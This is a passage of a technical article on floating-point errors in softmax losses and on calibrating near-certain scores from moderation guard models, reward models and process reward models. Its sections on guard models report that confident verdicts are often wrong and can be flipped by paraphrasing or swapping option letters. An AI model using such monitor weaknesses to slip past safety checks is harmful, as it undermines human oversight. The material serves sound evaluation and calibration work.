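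m* ≈ ln(1/ε)

With Adam's usual ε of 10^(−8), the margin should settle at 18.4. This is slightly past the fp32 cliff at 16.6, so standard code hits the cliff first. With an ε of 10^(−7) or more, the margin settles at 16.1 or lower, and the spikes don't occur. Barron and colleagues tested the formula using the repaired loss. For ε of 10^(−8), 10^(−12) and 10^(−16), the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, against predictions of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

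At a large margin m, the predicted chance of error is about e^(−m). A model that settles at this balance therefore predicts a chance of error of roughly ε on the examples it has memorised, or 1 in 100 million with the usual setting. That figure comes from a constant in the optimiser and does not reflect how often the model is wrong.

### What the repair did for grokking

Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31 for 10,000 epochs, with weight decay and the usual ε. They varied the loss and the precision of its input logits.

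| Precision | Test accuracy, standard loss | Test accuracy, repaired loss | Final margin, standard loss | Final margin, repaired loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| fp32 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| fp64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 17.9 | 17.9 |

With the standard loss, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 7.4 points in bf16 and 5.4 in fp32, so the average gain in accuracy is only about one standard deviation. The margins are clearer evidence, because they stayed below the cliff in both formats with the standard loss, but with the repaired loss they rose above it and settled at the same value in all three.

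Liu and colleagues forced the gradients to add up to zero, which works less well than repairing the loss. Their method removes the spikes but spreads the missing gradient over all the logits, so the correct class's logit gets only a small part of the gradient it should receive. At an ε of 10^(−12), test accuracy was 49% with this method and 99.6% with the repaired loss.

There is some disagreement about whether the spikes are harmful. On modular division, Liu and colleagues found that each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. Barron and colleagues suggest that in networks with layer normalisation and no weight decay, a spike inflates the weights and so acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate. In a network without layer normalisation or weight decay, one spike reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the same network reached 85% with the repaired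 loss. Any benefit seems to come from the lower learning rate, which a developer could set directly and more safely.

### Softmax Cancellation

Barron and colleagues found a second rounding error, which they call Softmax Cancellation. It occurs in distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. The gradient on each student logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. As the student gets close to the teacher, the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers that it has already rounded, and most of what remains is rounding error. Unlike Softmax Collapse, Softmax Cancellation doesn't require extreme probabilities.

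Suppose the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the student's differ from them by −10^(−7), 10^(−7) and 0. In fp32, the standard gradient on the second logit is just over a third of its correct value, and the gradient on the third has the wrong sign. Even if the logits are identical, the gradient can be nonzero, because libraries calculate p and q by slightly different sequences of operations. Maaz found this when testing the PyTorch library with logits as ordinary as 0 and 1.

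The repair starts from the differences between the logits, δ_k = z_student,k − z_teacher,k, before any rounding to probabilities:

d_k = δ_k − Σ_i p_i δ_i

r_k = d_k − log1p(Σ_i p_i expm1(d_i))

q_k − p_k = p_k × expm1(r_k)

The function expm1(x) calculates e^x − 1 accurately for small x. Here r_k is the logarithm of q_k/p_k. If the student and teacher have the same logits, every line gives exactly zero.

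To test whether the error matters, Barron and colleagues gave a student its teacher's exact weights and trained it for 2,000 steps, which should have left the weights unchanged. In bf16, Adam amplified the leftover gradients enough to drive the student away from the teacher and lower its accuracy. In fp32, the student drifted briefly and then stayed very slightly away from the teacher. With the repaired loss, the student's weights did not change in any format.

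### Does this matter in large models?

These networks are tiny, and researchers kept training most of them long after they had fitted their data. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The evidence so far suggests that the effect in such training is small.

Liu and colleagues looked for the collapse in a language model with 110 million parameters. In each training step, about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero, often in stock phrases such as "example.org". But calculating the loss in fp64 didn't keep the logits smaller. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 498, compared with 183 in fp32. Liu and colleagues think that common words increase the logits for a different reason, and that the rounding error partly counteracts this.

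The collapse is more common in reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found it on 30% to 40% of tokens when they trained Qwen3 models, mostly in formatting and programming syntax. Recalculating the affected gradients in fp64 made much less difference than their other numerical fixes because the gradients were so small.

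One of those other fixes was to stop rounding log-probabilities. Many reinforcement learning methods compare a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and stop reinforcing the token once the ratio leaves a set range. A common software setup rounded the log-probabilities to bf16 before this comparison. Near −5, bf16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so a ratio computed from two of them can be off by about 3%. Petrenko and colleagues found that the rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when they removed it and also trained in fp16 instead of bf16, one model's entropy rose during training instead of collapsing as it had before.

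### When the other answer is missing from the list

Developers who use a model through a commercial API usually can't see its logits. The API returns log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, typically 20, and the label a developer needs may not be among them.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, used language models to label the moral values in a text with 1 or 0. They rescaled the probabilities of the two labels to add up to 1 if both were in the top 20 tokens, and gave the chosen label a probability of 1.0 if the opposite label was missing.

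A list of the 20 most likely tokens limits the probability of a missing label but doesn't show that it is zero. In one illustration, the label "0" has a log-probability of −0.01, or a probability of 0.990, and "1" is missing. The other 19 tokens on the list must each be at least as likely as "1", and they share the remaining 1% with it. The probability of "1" is therefore at most about 0.0005, and the rescaled probability of "0" is between 0.9995 and 1. On the logit scale, that range runs from 7.6 to infinity. The probability of the least likely token on the list is also an upper limit for "1", and often a tighter one. If it is 10^(−7), the logit is at least 16.

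Assigning 1.0 to all such texts ties them, and a single wrong label among them makes the average cross-entropy infinite. It affects a ranking less if few labels are missing. Gulati and Wunder recalculated their yes/no scores from the top 20 tokens alone, and the chance that a correct answer outranked an incorrect one changed by less than 0.0001. They gave a neutral 0.5 to answers with both verdicts missing, which were at most 7 of 4,883. Truncation is a bigger problem for verdicts that follow written reasoning, because even the correct label can fall outside the top 20, as it did in Xu's fact-checking experiment.

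An API can also return numbers that aren't probabilities. DeepSeek's API returned −9999.0 for every candidate token under every setting Chen and colleagues tried. With that value, their formula would have given every text a score of 0 or 1, so they used other models wherever they needed probabilities.

### What to store

For a monitor with two labels, it is best to store the logit in fp32. Both probabilities can be computed from it, as σ(z) and σ(−z), and the smaller one keeps its precision. At a million requests a day, the logits take up 4 megabytes a day.

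With more labels, developers should store either all the label logits or the log-probability of every label, calculated from the logits with log1p. The log-probability of a near-certain label is near 0, where floating-point numbers are closely spaced. For example, ln 0.99999 is about −0.00001. But if the probability has already rounded to 1, its logarithm is 0, and converting it to fp32 afterwards does not recover the lost precision.

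Logits in bf16 are too coarse for many purposes. Between 8 and 16, bf16 numbers are 1/16 apart, so rewards of 13.70 and 13.71 become the same number. Text logs also round, and one that prints four decimal places turns 0.99996 into 1.0000. If the scores come from an API that returns only the highest log-probabilities, the log should include the lowest one returned, so that a missing label gets an upper limit instead of a probability of zero.

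## How often are near-certain outputs wrong?

Near-certain outputs are wrong much more often than their probabilities imply. In recent tests, moderation models were wrong in 4% to 33% of their most confident verdicts. The standard measure of calibration barely reflects these errors, so a model can look well calibrated even when its probabilities near 0 and 1 are badly wrong.

### What the calibration error averages away

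The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9999 and gets ten wrong. Its accuracy is 0.99, so its ECE is 0.0099, or about one percentage point. Most evaluators would call that ECE excellent, even though the monitor made a hundred times as many errors as the 0.1 expected at that confidence.

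Binning can hide even more, because with ten bins, every confidence from 0.9 to 1 falls into the same one. Suppose half of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.9999 and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 96% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both about 95.5%, so the ECE is almost zero. But the near-certain half contains 25 errors, while its probabilities implied an average of 0.05.

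*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) also reports the average calibration error, which gives each bin the same weight no matter how few predictions it holds. For one set of predictions about very hard mathematics problems, the ECE was 24% and the average calibration error was 49%.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, evaluate each prediction separately. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Log loss is another name for cross-entropy. The table applies all three measures to 1,000 predictions with ten errors, at three levels of confidence.

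| Confidence | Errors implied | Errors made | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| 0.999999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.138 |

One wrong prediction can add at most 1 to the Brier total. It adds 0.98 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.9998 at 0.9999, so the Brier score barely distinguishes a justified 0.99 from an unjustified 0.9999. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single error adds 4.6 at 0.99, 9.2 at 0.9999 and 13.8 at 0.999999.

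Both measures are lowest on average for a model that reports the true probabilities, but extra confidence improves log loss only at a lower error rate. Raising a group of predictions from 0.99 to 0.9999 improves the Brier score if fewer than about 1 in 200 of them are wrong, and log loss if fewer than about 1 in 460 are. Too much confidence also worsens log loss far more than the Brier score, by 65% compared with 1% between the first two rows of the table.

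Log loss is so sensitive to confident errors that a few predictions can decide the result. If a probability has rounded to exactly 1 and the prediction is wrong, the loss is infinite. Evaluation code commonly prevents this by clipping probabilities just short of 0 and 1, so the penalty for such an error depends on the clipping limit. It is 16.1 for a limit of 10^(−7) and 34.5 for a limit of 10^(−15). Two teams with different limits can therefore get quite different losses from the same predictions. A mislabelled example also adds as much to the loss as a real error. For these reasons, it helps to publish counts next to the log loss, such as the number of predictions above 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 and the number of errors in each group.

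### Moderation models

Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve data sets. The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. ECE varied widely between data sets, from 4.4% to 33.8% for WildGuard on prompts. It also depended on which language model had written the text. On responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for those written by Qwen and 37.3% for those written by Koala.

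A high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On the jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 92.8%. With that F1 score, at most about 13% of its predictions can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 of the 35 points. The rest must come from correct predictions made with too little confidence.

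A July 2026 study by Hu tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. All six are older open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half | ECE | Log loss |
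|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 12.6% | 1.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 19.5% | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 19.7% | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 12.7% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 36.8% | 1.42 |

When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 99% for both Qwen models, so if their probabilities were accurate, the error rate in the most confident half would be at most about 1%. The actual error rates in that half were 4.4% and 8.4%.

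All six models had a log loss above 0.69, the loss from answering 0.5 to every item, although all were right more than half the time. Qwen2.5-7B's correct predictions can have added little to its loss, so its errors must have had an average loss of about 12, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 150,000.

ECE can hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same ECE, but Qwen2.5-32B has twice the log loss despite making fewer than half as many errors. Qwen2.5-32B is usually right, but when it is wrong, it assigns the correct label a probability near zero. OLMo-2-7B is only moderately confident when it is wrong.

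A pooled figure also doesn't show which kind of item a model gets wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the benign items. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones. Some of this error may not be miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated monitor shows a gap between confidence and accuracy within each class. If it gives ten items an 80% chance of harm and eight are harmful, its confidence is 80% on every item, but its accuracy is 100% on the harmful items and 0% on the benign ones.

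Someone who runs a monitor doesn't know the true class of each item, so it is more useful to group items by verdict than by class. Hu's error rates imply that about 52% of Llama-3.1-8B's "flag" verdicts were right, compared with about 82% of OLMo-2-7B's. Only about 63% of OLMo-2-7B's "do not flag" verdicts were right.

Dedicated guards were better calibrated. Their ECEs ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 20.5% for the general-purpose models on the same items. Part of this advantage may exist because WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping benchmarks, the guards' average ECE was 13%.

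ShieldGemma also missed 50% of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a confident "safe" can be correct under that policy and wrong under the benchmark's. A developer who deploys it still has to deal with the harmful items it misses.

### When rewording changes the verdict

Some confident errors can be detected without labels. If two texts mean the same thing and a guard model classifies one as safe and the other as unsafe, at least one verdict is wrong. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used this to test six guard models in *Guarding the Meaning*. They had a language model paraphrase responses and discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then counted how often at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict.

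Paraphrasing a response reversed the guards' confident "unsafe" verdicts much more often than their confident "safe" ones. When a guard had given the original response at least a 75% chance of being safe, a paraphrase reversed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. When the guard had given it at most a 25% chance, a paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Both probability ranges are much wider than the near-certain one, and the percentages appear to come from a few dozen responses or fewer, but the difference is large and appears in all six models.

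One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. Both are harmless refusals, and the word "unsafe" may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced a whole prompt with the word "unsafe". The original Llama-Guard gave that prompt an 18% chance of being safe, compared with 76% for a blank prompt.

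The option letters can also affect the answer. Hu first asked the models to choose (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it, then swapped the letters. On a set of everyday moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones before the swap. After the swap, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. Its answers on this set seem to have depended more on the letter than on the action.

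Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards to give a response and its paraphrases similar scores, which reduced expected calibration error by up to 40% without new labels.

### Reward models

A larger difference between two rewards usually means a more reliable preference. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on users' reactions to chatbot answers. On one benchmark, the models scored the better response higher in 77% to 78% of pairs. Accuracy rose to 87% on the half of the pairs with the largest score differences, so the difference is useful for deciding which pairs need a second opinion, but the models were still wrong on 13% of that more confident half.

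Peng and colleagues fitted a curve that converts score differences into probabilities, then measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. They fitted the curve on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, so these figures measure calibration on pairs similar to those used to fit the curve.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model name the better of two responses in a single token, and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose steadily with this gap on chat, code and mathematics pairs. The finished system accepts the initial verdict if the gap is at least 5, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.993. Otherwise the model writes out a comparison and gives a second verdict.

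Their results give a rough lower limit on how often the near-certain verdicts were wrong. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the system was 81.9% accurate with this rule and 84.2% accurate when it wrote a comparison for every pair. The two versions differ only on pairs with a gap of at least 5, so writing a comparison must have corrected near-certain mistakes on at least 2.3% of all pairs. The error rate among near-certain verdicts must therefore have been at least 2.3%, whereas the probabilities implied an error rate of at most 0.7%.

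Training can improve a reward model's calibration along with its accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a model rate each response from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities of all nine digits. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70%. A model trained on preferences had an ECE of 10.6% and an accuracy of 81%. Another, also trained on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 91%.

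Some of the last improvement may come from the choice of test. The evaluation grouped ratings into three quality levels because fine-grained ratings are noisy, and only the last model had trained on labels of that kind. Some RewardBench examples are also known to appear in training data. A model can be near-certain and correct about a pair it has already seen, which makes its calibration look better than it will be on new pairs.

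In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested existing reward models on the newer RewardBench 2 without recalibrating them. Each model scored four responses, and a softmax over the four rewards gave each response's probability of being the best. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following exact instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a small slip can make an entire answer wrong.

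They also doubt that anyone would care whether an extremely unlikely ranking of ten items has a probability of 0.00001 or 0.00002. That seems fair for rankings, but for a monitor that handles many cases, such a difference doubles the number of wrong verdicts.

### Predicting success before the answer is finished

Process reward models score a solution step by step while a language model is still writing it. Developers often treat the score as the chance that the finished answer will be correct. Park and colleagues checked this by having language models complete each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers.

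A leading process reward model was mostly too optimistic when tested on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the much harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on AIME for five of the six language models whose solutions it scored, and for one, R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE rose from 11% to 51%. On MATH500, the overestimate was largest for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, with an ECE of 28%. On AIME, however, Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest ECE, possibly because its steps there were bad enough for the reward model to detect.

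A process reward model doesn't know which language model will write the rest of the solution, so it can't give a strong and a weak model different chances from the same starting point. The effect is most extreme before the first step. Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many attempts each problem needed for a 99% chance of at least one success:

attempts = ln(1 − 0.99) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

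The rule allows one attempt when the predicted chance of success p is 0.99 or more. With the original scores, it allowed an average of 1.25 attempts per AIME problem, so at least three quarters of the problems must have had a predicted chance that high. Yet Llama-3.2-1B succeeded in only 0.4% of its attempts, and the best of the six models in 14%. This test was unusually harsh because the reward model had learned to judge steps of a solution and was given only the question, but it still produced scores and the rule used them.

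On MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B reached 48% accuracy when the reward model picked the best of 64 attempts, but 23% when the reward model's original scores determined the number of attempts. Park and colleagues then retrained the reward model's last layer on the measured success rates. With the new scores, Llama reached 46% accuracy and needed about a third fewer attempts.

The retraining reduced ECE for every language model on both sets. The lowest value was 0.4%, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, but this model almost never solves an AIME problem, so predicting near 0 for every problem would do about as well. With equal weight for each bin, the error was still 13%.

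### How wrong labels limit what a test can show

A test of near-certain outputs can't be more accurate than its labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect monitor appears to be 99% accurate. More generally, if a share ε of the labels is wrong at random and the monitor's true error rate is e, the apparent error rate is

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, no realistic test set could distinguish a perfect monitor from one that makes one error in ten thousand, because the first appears to be wrong 5.00% of the time and the second 5.01%.

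Wrong labels are too common in these benchmarks for raw error counts to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, even though the labels of clear-cut items are probably better than average. Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks. The published agreement scores imply that one model disagreed with the original labels on about 8 items and the other on about 10, or 5% to 7% of the total. About half of these disagreements were among the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark. The two models mostly agreed with each other on those items, though they may share some mistakes.

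Users' reactions are even noisier. Peng and colleagues found that some users complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. They corrected 572 such labels, or 0.3% of about 186,000. Without those corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal was 29% instead of 90%. The mistaken labels were few, but they all penalized correct refusals of dangerous requests.

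The error rate of near-certain scores also depends on how common harmful requests are. Roughly half of Hu's test items are harmful, whereas harmful requests are rare in most real traffic. If harmful and benign items otherwise look the same as in the test, then by Bayes' rule, moving from 50% harmful to 1% divides the odds of harm by 99, which lowers the logit by 4.6. A score of 0.9999 that was accurate on the balanced set then means a 99.0% chance of harm, or 91% if only one request in a thousand is harmful. The same shift makes near-certain "safe" verdicts more reliable than they were in the test.

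Wrong labels also do more damage when harmful messages are rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful and 1% of all labels are wrong, about nine in ten messages labelled "harmful" are harmless.

The number of items is a further limit, since a perfectly calibrated monitor with a confidence of 0.9999 on all of Hu's 1,400 or so items would be expected to make 0.14 errors. But people can check the labels of near-certain predictions quickly, because there are few apparent errors to read. The earlier example of 1,000 predictions at 0.9999 has ten apparent errors. If six of them turn out to have wrong labels, four real errors remain, which is still 40 times as many as the probabilities implied. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases where the monitor and the label agree, since both can be wrong about the same message.

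## What can temperature scaling repair?

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, which lowers a model's confidence if the number is above 1. It can remove most of a monitor's average overconfidence, and fitting it takes a few hundred labelled cases and no retraining. But it doesn't change which of two labels a model scores higher, and it can leave the most extreme scores badly wrong.

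### One number for every logit

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed the method after finding that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than accurate, while a small, older one was not. The developer sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on and finds the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on them. The model then divides its logits by T before applying the sigmoid or softmax:

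p_T = σ(z / T)

With two labels, this raises the odds to the power 1/T:

p_T / (1 − p_T) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 0.9999 becomes 0.99 and 0.9 becomes 0.75. A temperature below 1 makes an underconfident model more confident.

For the earlier monitor that got ten of 1,000 predictions wrong at a confidence of 0.9999, the best T is almost exactly 2, which lowers the confidence to the 0.99 that its accuracy supports. If confidence varies between cases, the log loss is lowest when

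Σ m_i × (predicted chance of error on case i) = Σ m_i, summed over the actual errors

where m_i is the logit margin before scaling. An error at a margin of 9.2 therefore has about four times the influence of an error at 2.2. But there is only one equation for the whole set, so too much confidence in one range can offset too little in another.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and returns σ(az + b). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0. The intercept b matters when a monitor is biased towards one label. The monitor that gave two harmful replies 0.9999 and 0.999, and two harmless ones 0.99 and 0.98, is strongly biased towards "harmful", and no temperature can lower any of these scores below 0.5. Subtracting 5.75 from each logit, which made the scores believable,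 is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −5.75.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested Platt scaling both on logits and directly on probabilities. Logits are the better choice for near-certain outputs, because a formula that takes probabilities as input can hardly separate 0.99 from 0.9999.

Isotonic regression sorts the held-out cases by score and fits a step function that never decreases. The height of each step is the share of harmful cases on it. The function can fit almost any pattern of miscalibration, but it has two drawbacks at the extremes. All scores on a step get the same probability, so cases that the monitor ranked differently become tied. And if the 300 highest-scoring held-out cases are all harmful, the top step is exactly 1, so a single harmless message in that range makes the log loss infinite.

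A variant called Venn–Abers prediction avoids such certainty. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, fit isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. If the two fits return p_0 and p_1, the final probability is p_1 / (1 − p_0 + p_1). A new case that scores above those 300 harmful ones gets p_0 = 300/301 and p_1 = 1, so its final probability is 0.997.

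Giovannotti and Gammerman tested this on yes-or-no questions with Llama 2, using about 2,500 labelled questions for calibration. Its calibration error was low at every temperature above 1. With temperature scaling alone, the best temperature was about 1.8 when they applied the softmax to the whole vocabulary and about 33 when they applied it only to "yes" and "no". A developer who changes how the score is computed therefore has to fit the temperature again.

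Berta and colleagues compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth functions did better than those that sort scores into bins. They tested the methods on tables and images, so the ranking may differ for language models.

### Gains in content moderation

Hu fitted one temperature, T, for each general-purpose model on a random half of the moderation items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits. The last column, calculated from T, shows what a confidence of 0.9999 becomes after scaling.

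| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | 0.9999 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 0.74 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures were large. Llama keeps a confidence of 0.99 after scaling only if its original logit was at least 41, which implies a chance of error of about 1 in 10^18. So severe a correction is reasonable because the model was wrong on a third of its more confident verdicts.

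Llama's ECE was still 11.8% after scaling, probably because it flags most harmless items and temperature scaling can't correct a bias towards one label. A reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B did better without any scaling, with an ECE of 10.9% and an accuracy of 82%, compared with Llama's accuracy of 54%.

Temperature scaling can do little for some models. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) had language models judge whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures reduced the ECE of Gemma-31B but made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. Neither model's answers changed.

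### The same alarms at a matched threshold

With two labels, temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so a monitor can raise the same alarms as before if its threshold is converted too. In the example of the four replies, scaling at T = 2 changes the scores to 0.990, 0.969, 0.909 and 0.875, and a threshold of 0.995 becomes 0.934. The two harmful replies are still above the threshold and the two harmless ones below it. A developer who sets the threshold to get a fixed false-alarm rate will also catch the same harmful cases with or without scaling.

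The threshold has to change with the scores. If the developer applies T = 2 but leaves the threshold at 0.995, the monitor flags none of the four replies.

Calibration is more useful to a developer who sets the threshold as a probability, for example by sending a reviewer every message with at least a 10% predicted chance of being harmful. This rule only makes sense if about one in ten messages with a prediction of 10% are harmful.

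With three or more labels, scaling can change the order of cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the scaled confidence as

1 / (1 + Σ_j r_j^(1/T))

where r_j is the probability of each other label divided by that of the favoured one. Suppose two verdicts both have a probability of 0.9999. In one, the remaining 0.0001 belongs to a single alternative, and T = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.99. In the other, 100 alternatives share the 0.0001 equally, and T = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.91. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* expects such changes of order to affect few cases in practice. They are easy to avoid in a monitor by applying the softmax to the two label tokens alone.

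### Guard models without a validation set

Developers often have no labelled examples from the traffic their monitor will handle. In their tests of guard models, Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other data sets. On responses, average ECE fell for eight of nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and it rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. On prompts, the largest drop was only 2.2 points.

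They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The developer gives the guard a blank prompt and records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". A blank prompt contains nothing to judge, so the method treats any preference as bias. It divides the probabilities for each real prompt by those for the blank one and rescales them to add up to 1. In logits, this is a subtraction:

z_new = z − z_blank

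Contextual calibration is Platt scaling with a = 1 and an intercept set by the blank prompt. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change labels. Llama-Guard2 gave the blank prompt a 98.9% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration adds 4.5 to the logit of harm for every prompt. This raises a 10% chance of harm to 91%.

Contextual calibration reduced average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by up to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14% to 24%. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and on those sets any shift towards "unsafe" reduces the error. Without those two sets, average ECE improves only for the original Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive. On responses, the method raised ECE for seven of nine guards, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11% to 33%.

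Batch calibration, a third method, estimates the bias from a guard's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled traffic. It can make calibration worse when the whole batch is harmful, because it treats a correct high average as bias. On one set with only harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6% to 31%.

None of the methods did well on jailbreak prompts. Averaged over the six guards, ECE was 51% without correction, 49% with temperature scaling and 44% with contextual calibration.

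### When the traffic changes

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later classify. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting a temperature on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, a collection of safety data, and measuring ECE on its test part. They compared it with a temperature fitted on 450 labelled examples from XSTest. For the original Llama-Guard on prompts, the WildGuardMix temperature lowered ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature lowered it to 26.0%. For Llama-Guard3 on responses, the WildGuardMix temperature lowered ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the XSTest temperature raised it to 13.0%.

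A temperature below 1 is riskier to transfer to new data because it makes wrong predictions more confident. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The fitted temperatures were below 1, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings. ECE changed little and not always in the same direction, so a developer checking only ECE would have missed the problem.

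*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean images, reduced ECE on clean images from 9.0% to 0.2% but raised it on very dark images from 65% to 76%. The confidence scores were nearly constant, and the figures roughly fit a model that is 90% confident about every image and correct on 99% of clean images and 25% of dark ones. A temperature of 0.5 would raise that model's confidence to 98.8%, which is closer to its accuracy on clean images but further from its accuracy on dark ones.

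### One temperature for clear and doubtful cases

Even when the distribution stays the same, a temperature fitted mostly to ordinary cases can leave near-certain probabilities wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 held-out cases. The monitor gives 9,900 of them a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of these. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.9999 and gets two wrong. Minimising log loss on those 100 cases alone would give a T of about 2.4, but minimising it on the full set gives 1.004. After scaling by 1.004, the monitor's confidence on the 100 cases still implies an error rate of 1 in 9,600, while the actual rate is 1 in 50. The ECE is too small to reveal this, at about 0.02% before scaling and 0.1% after.

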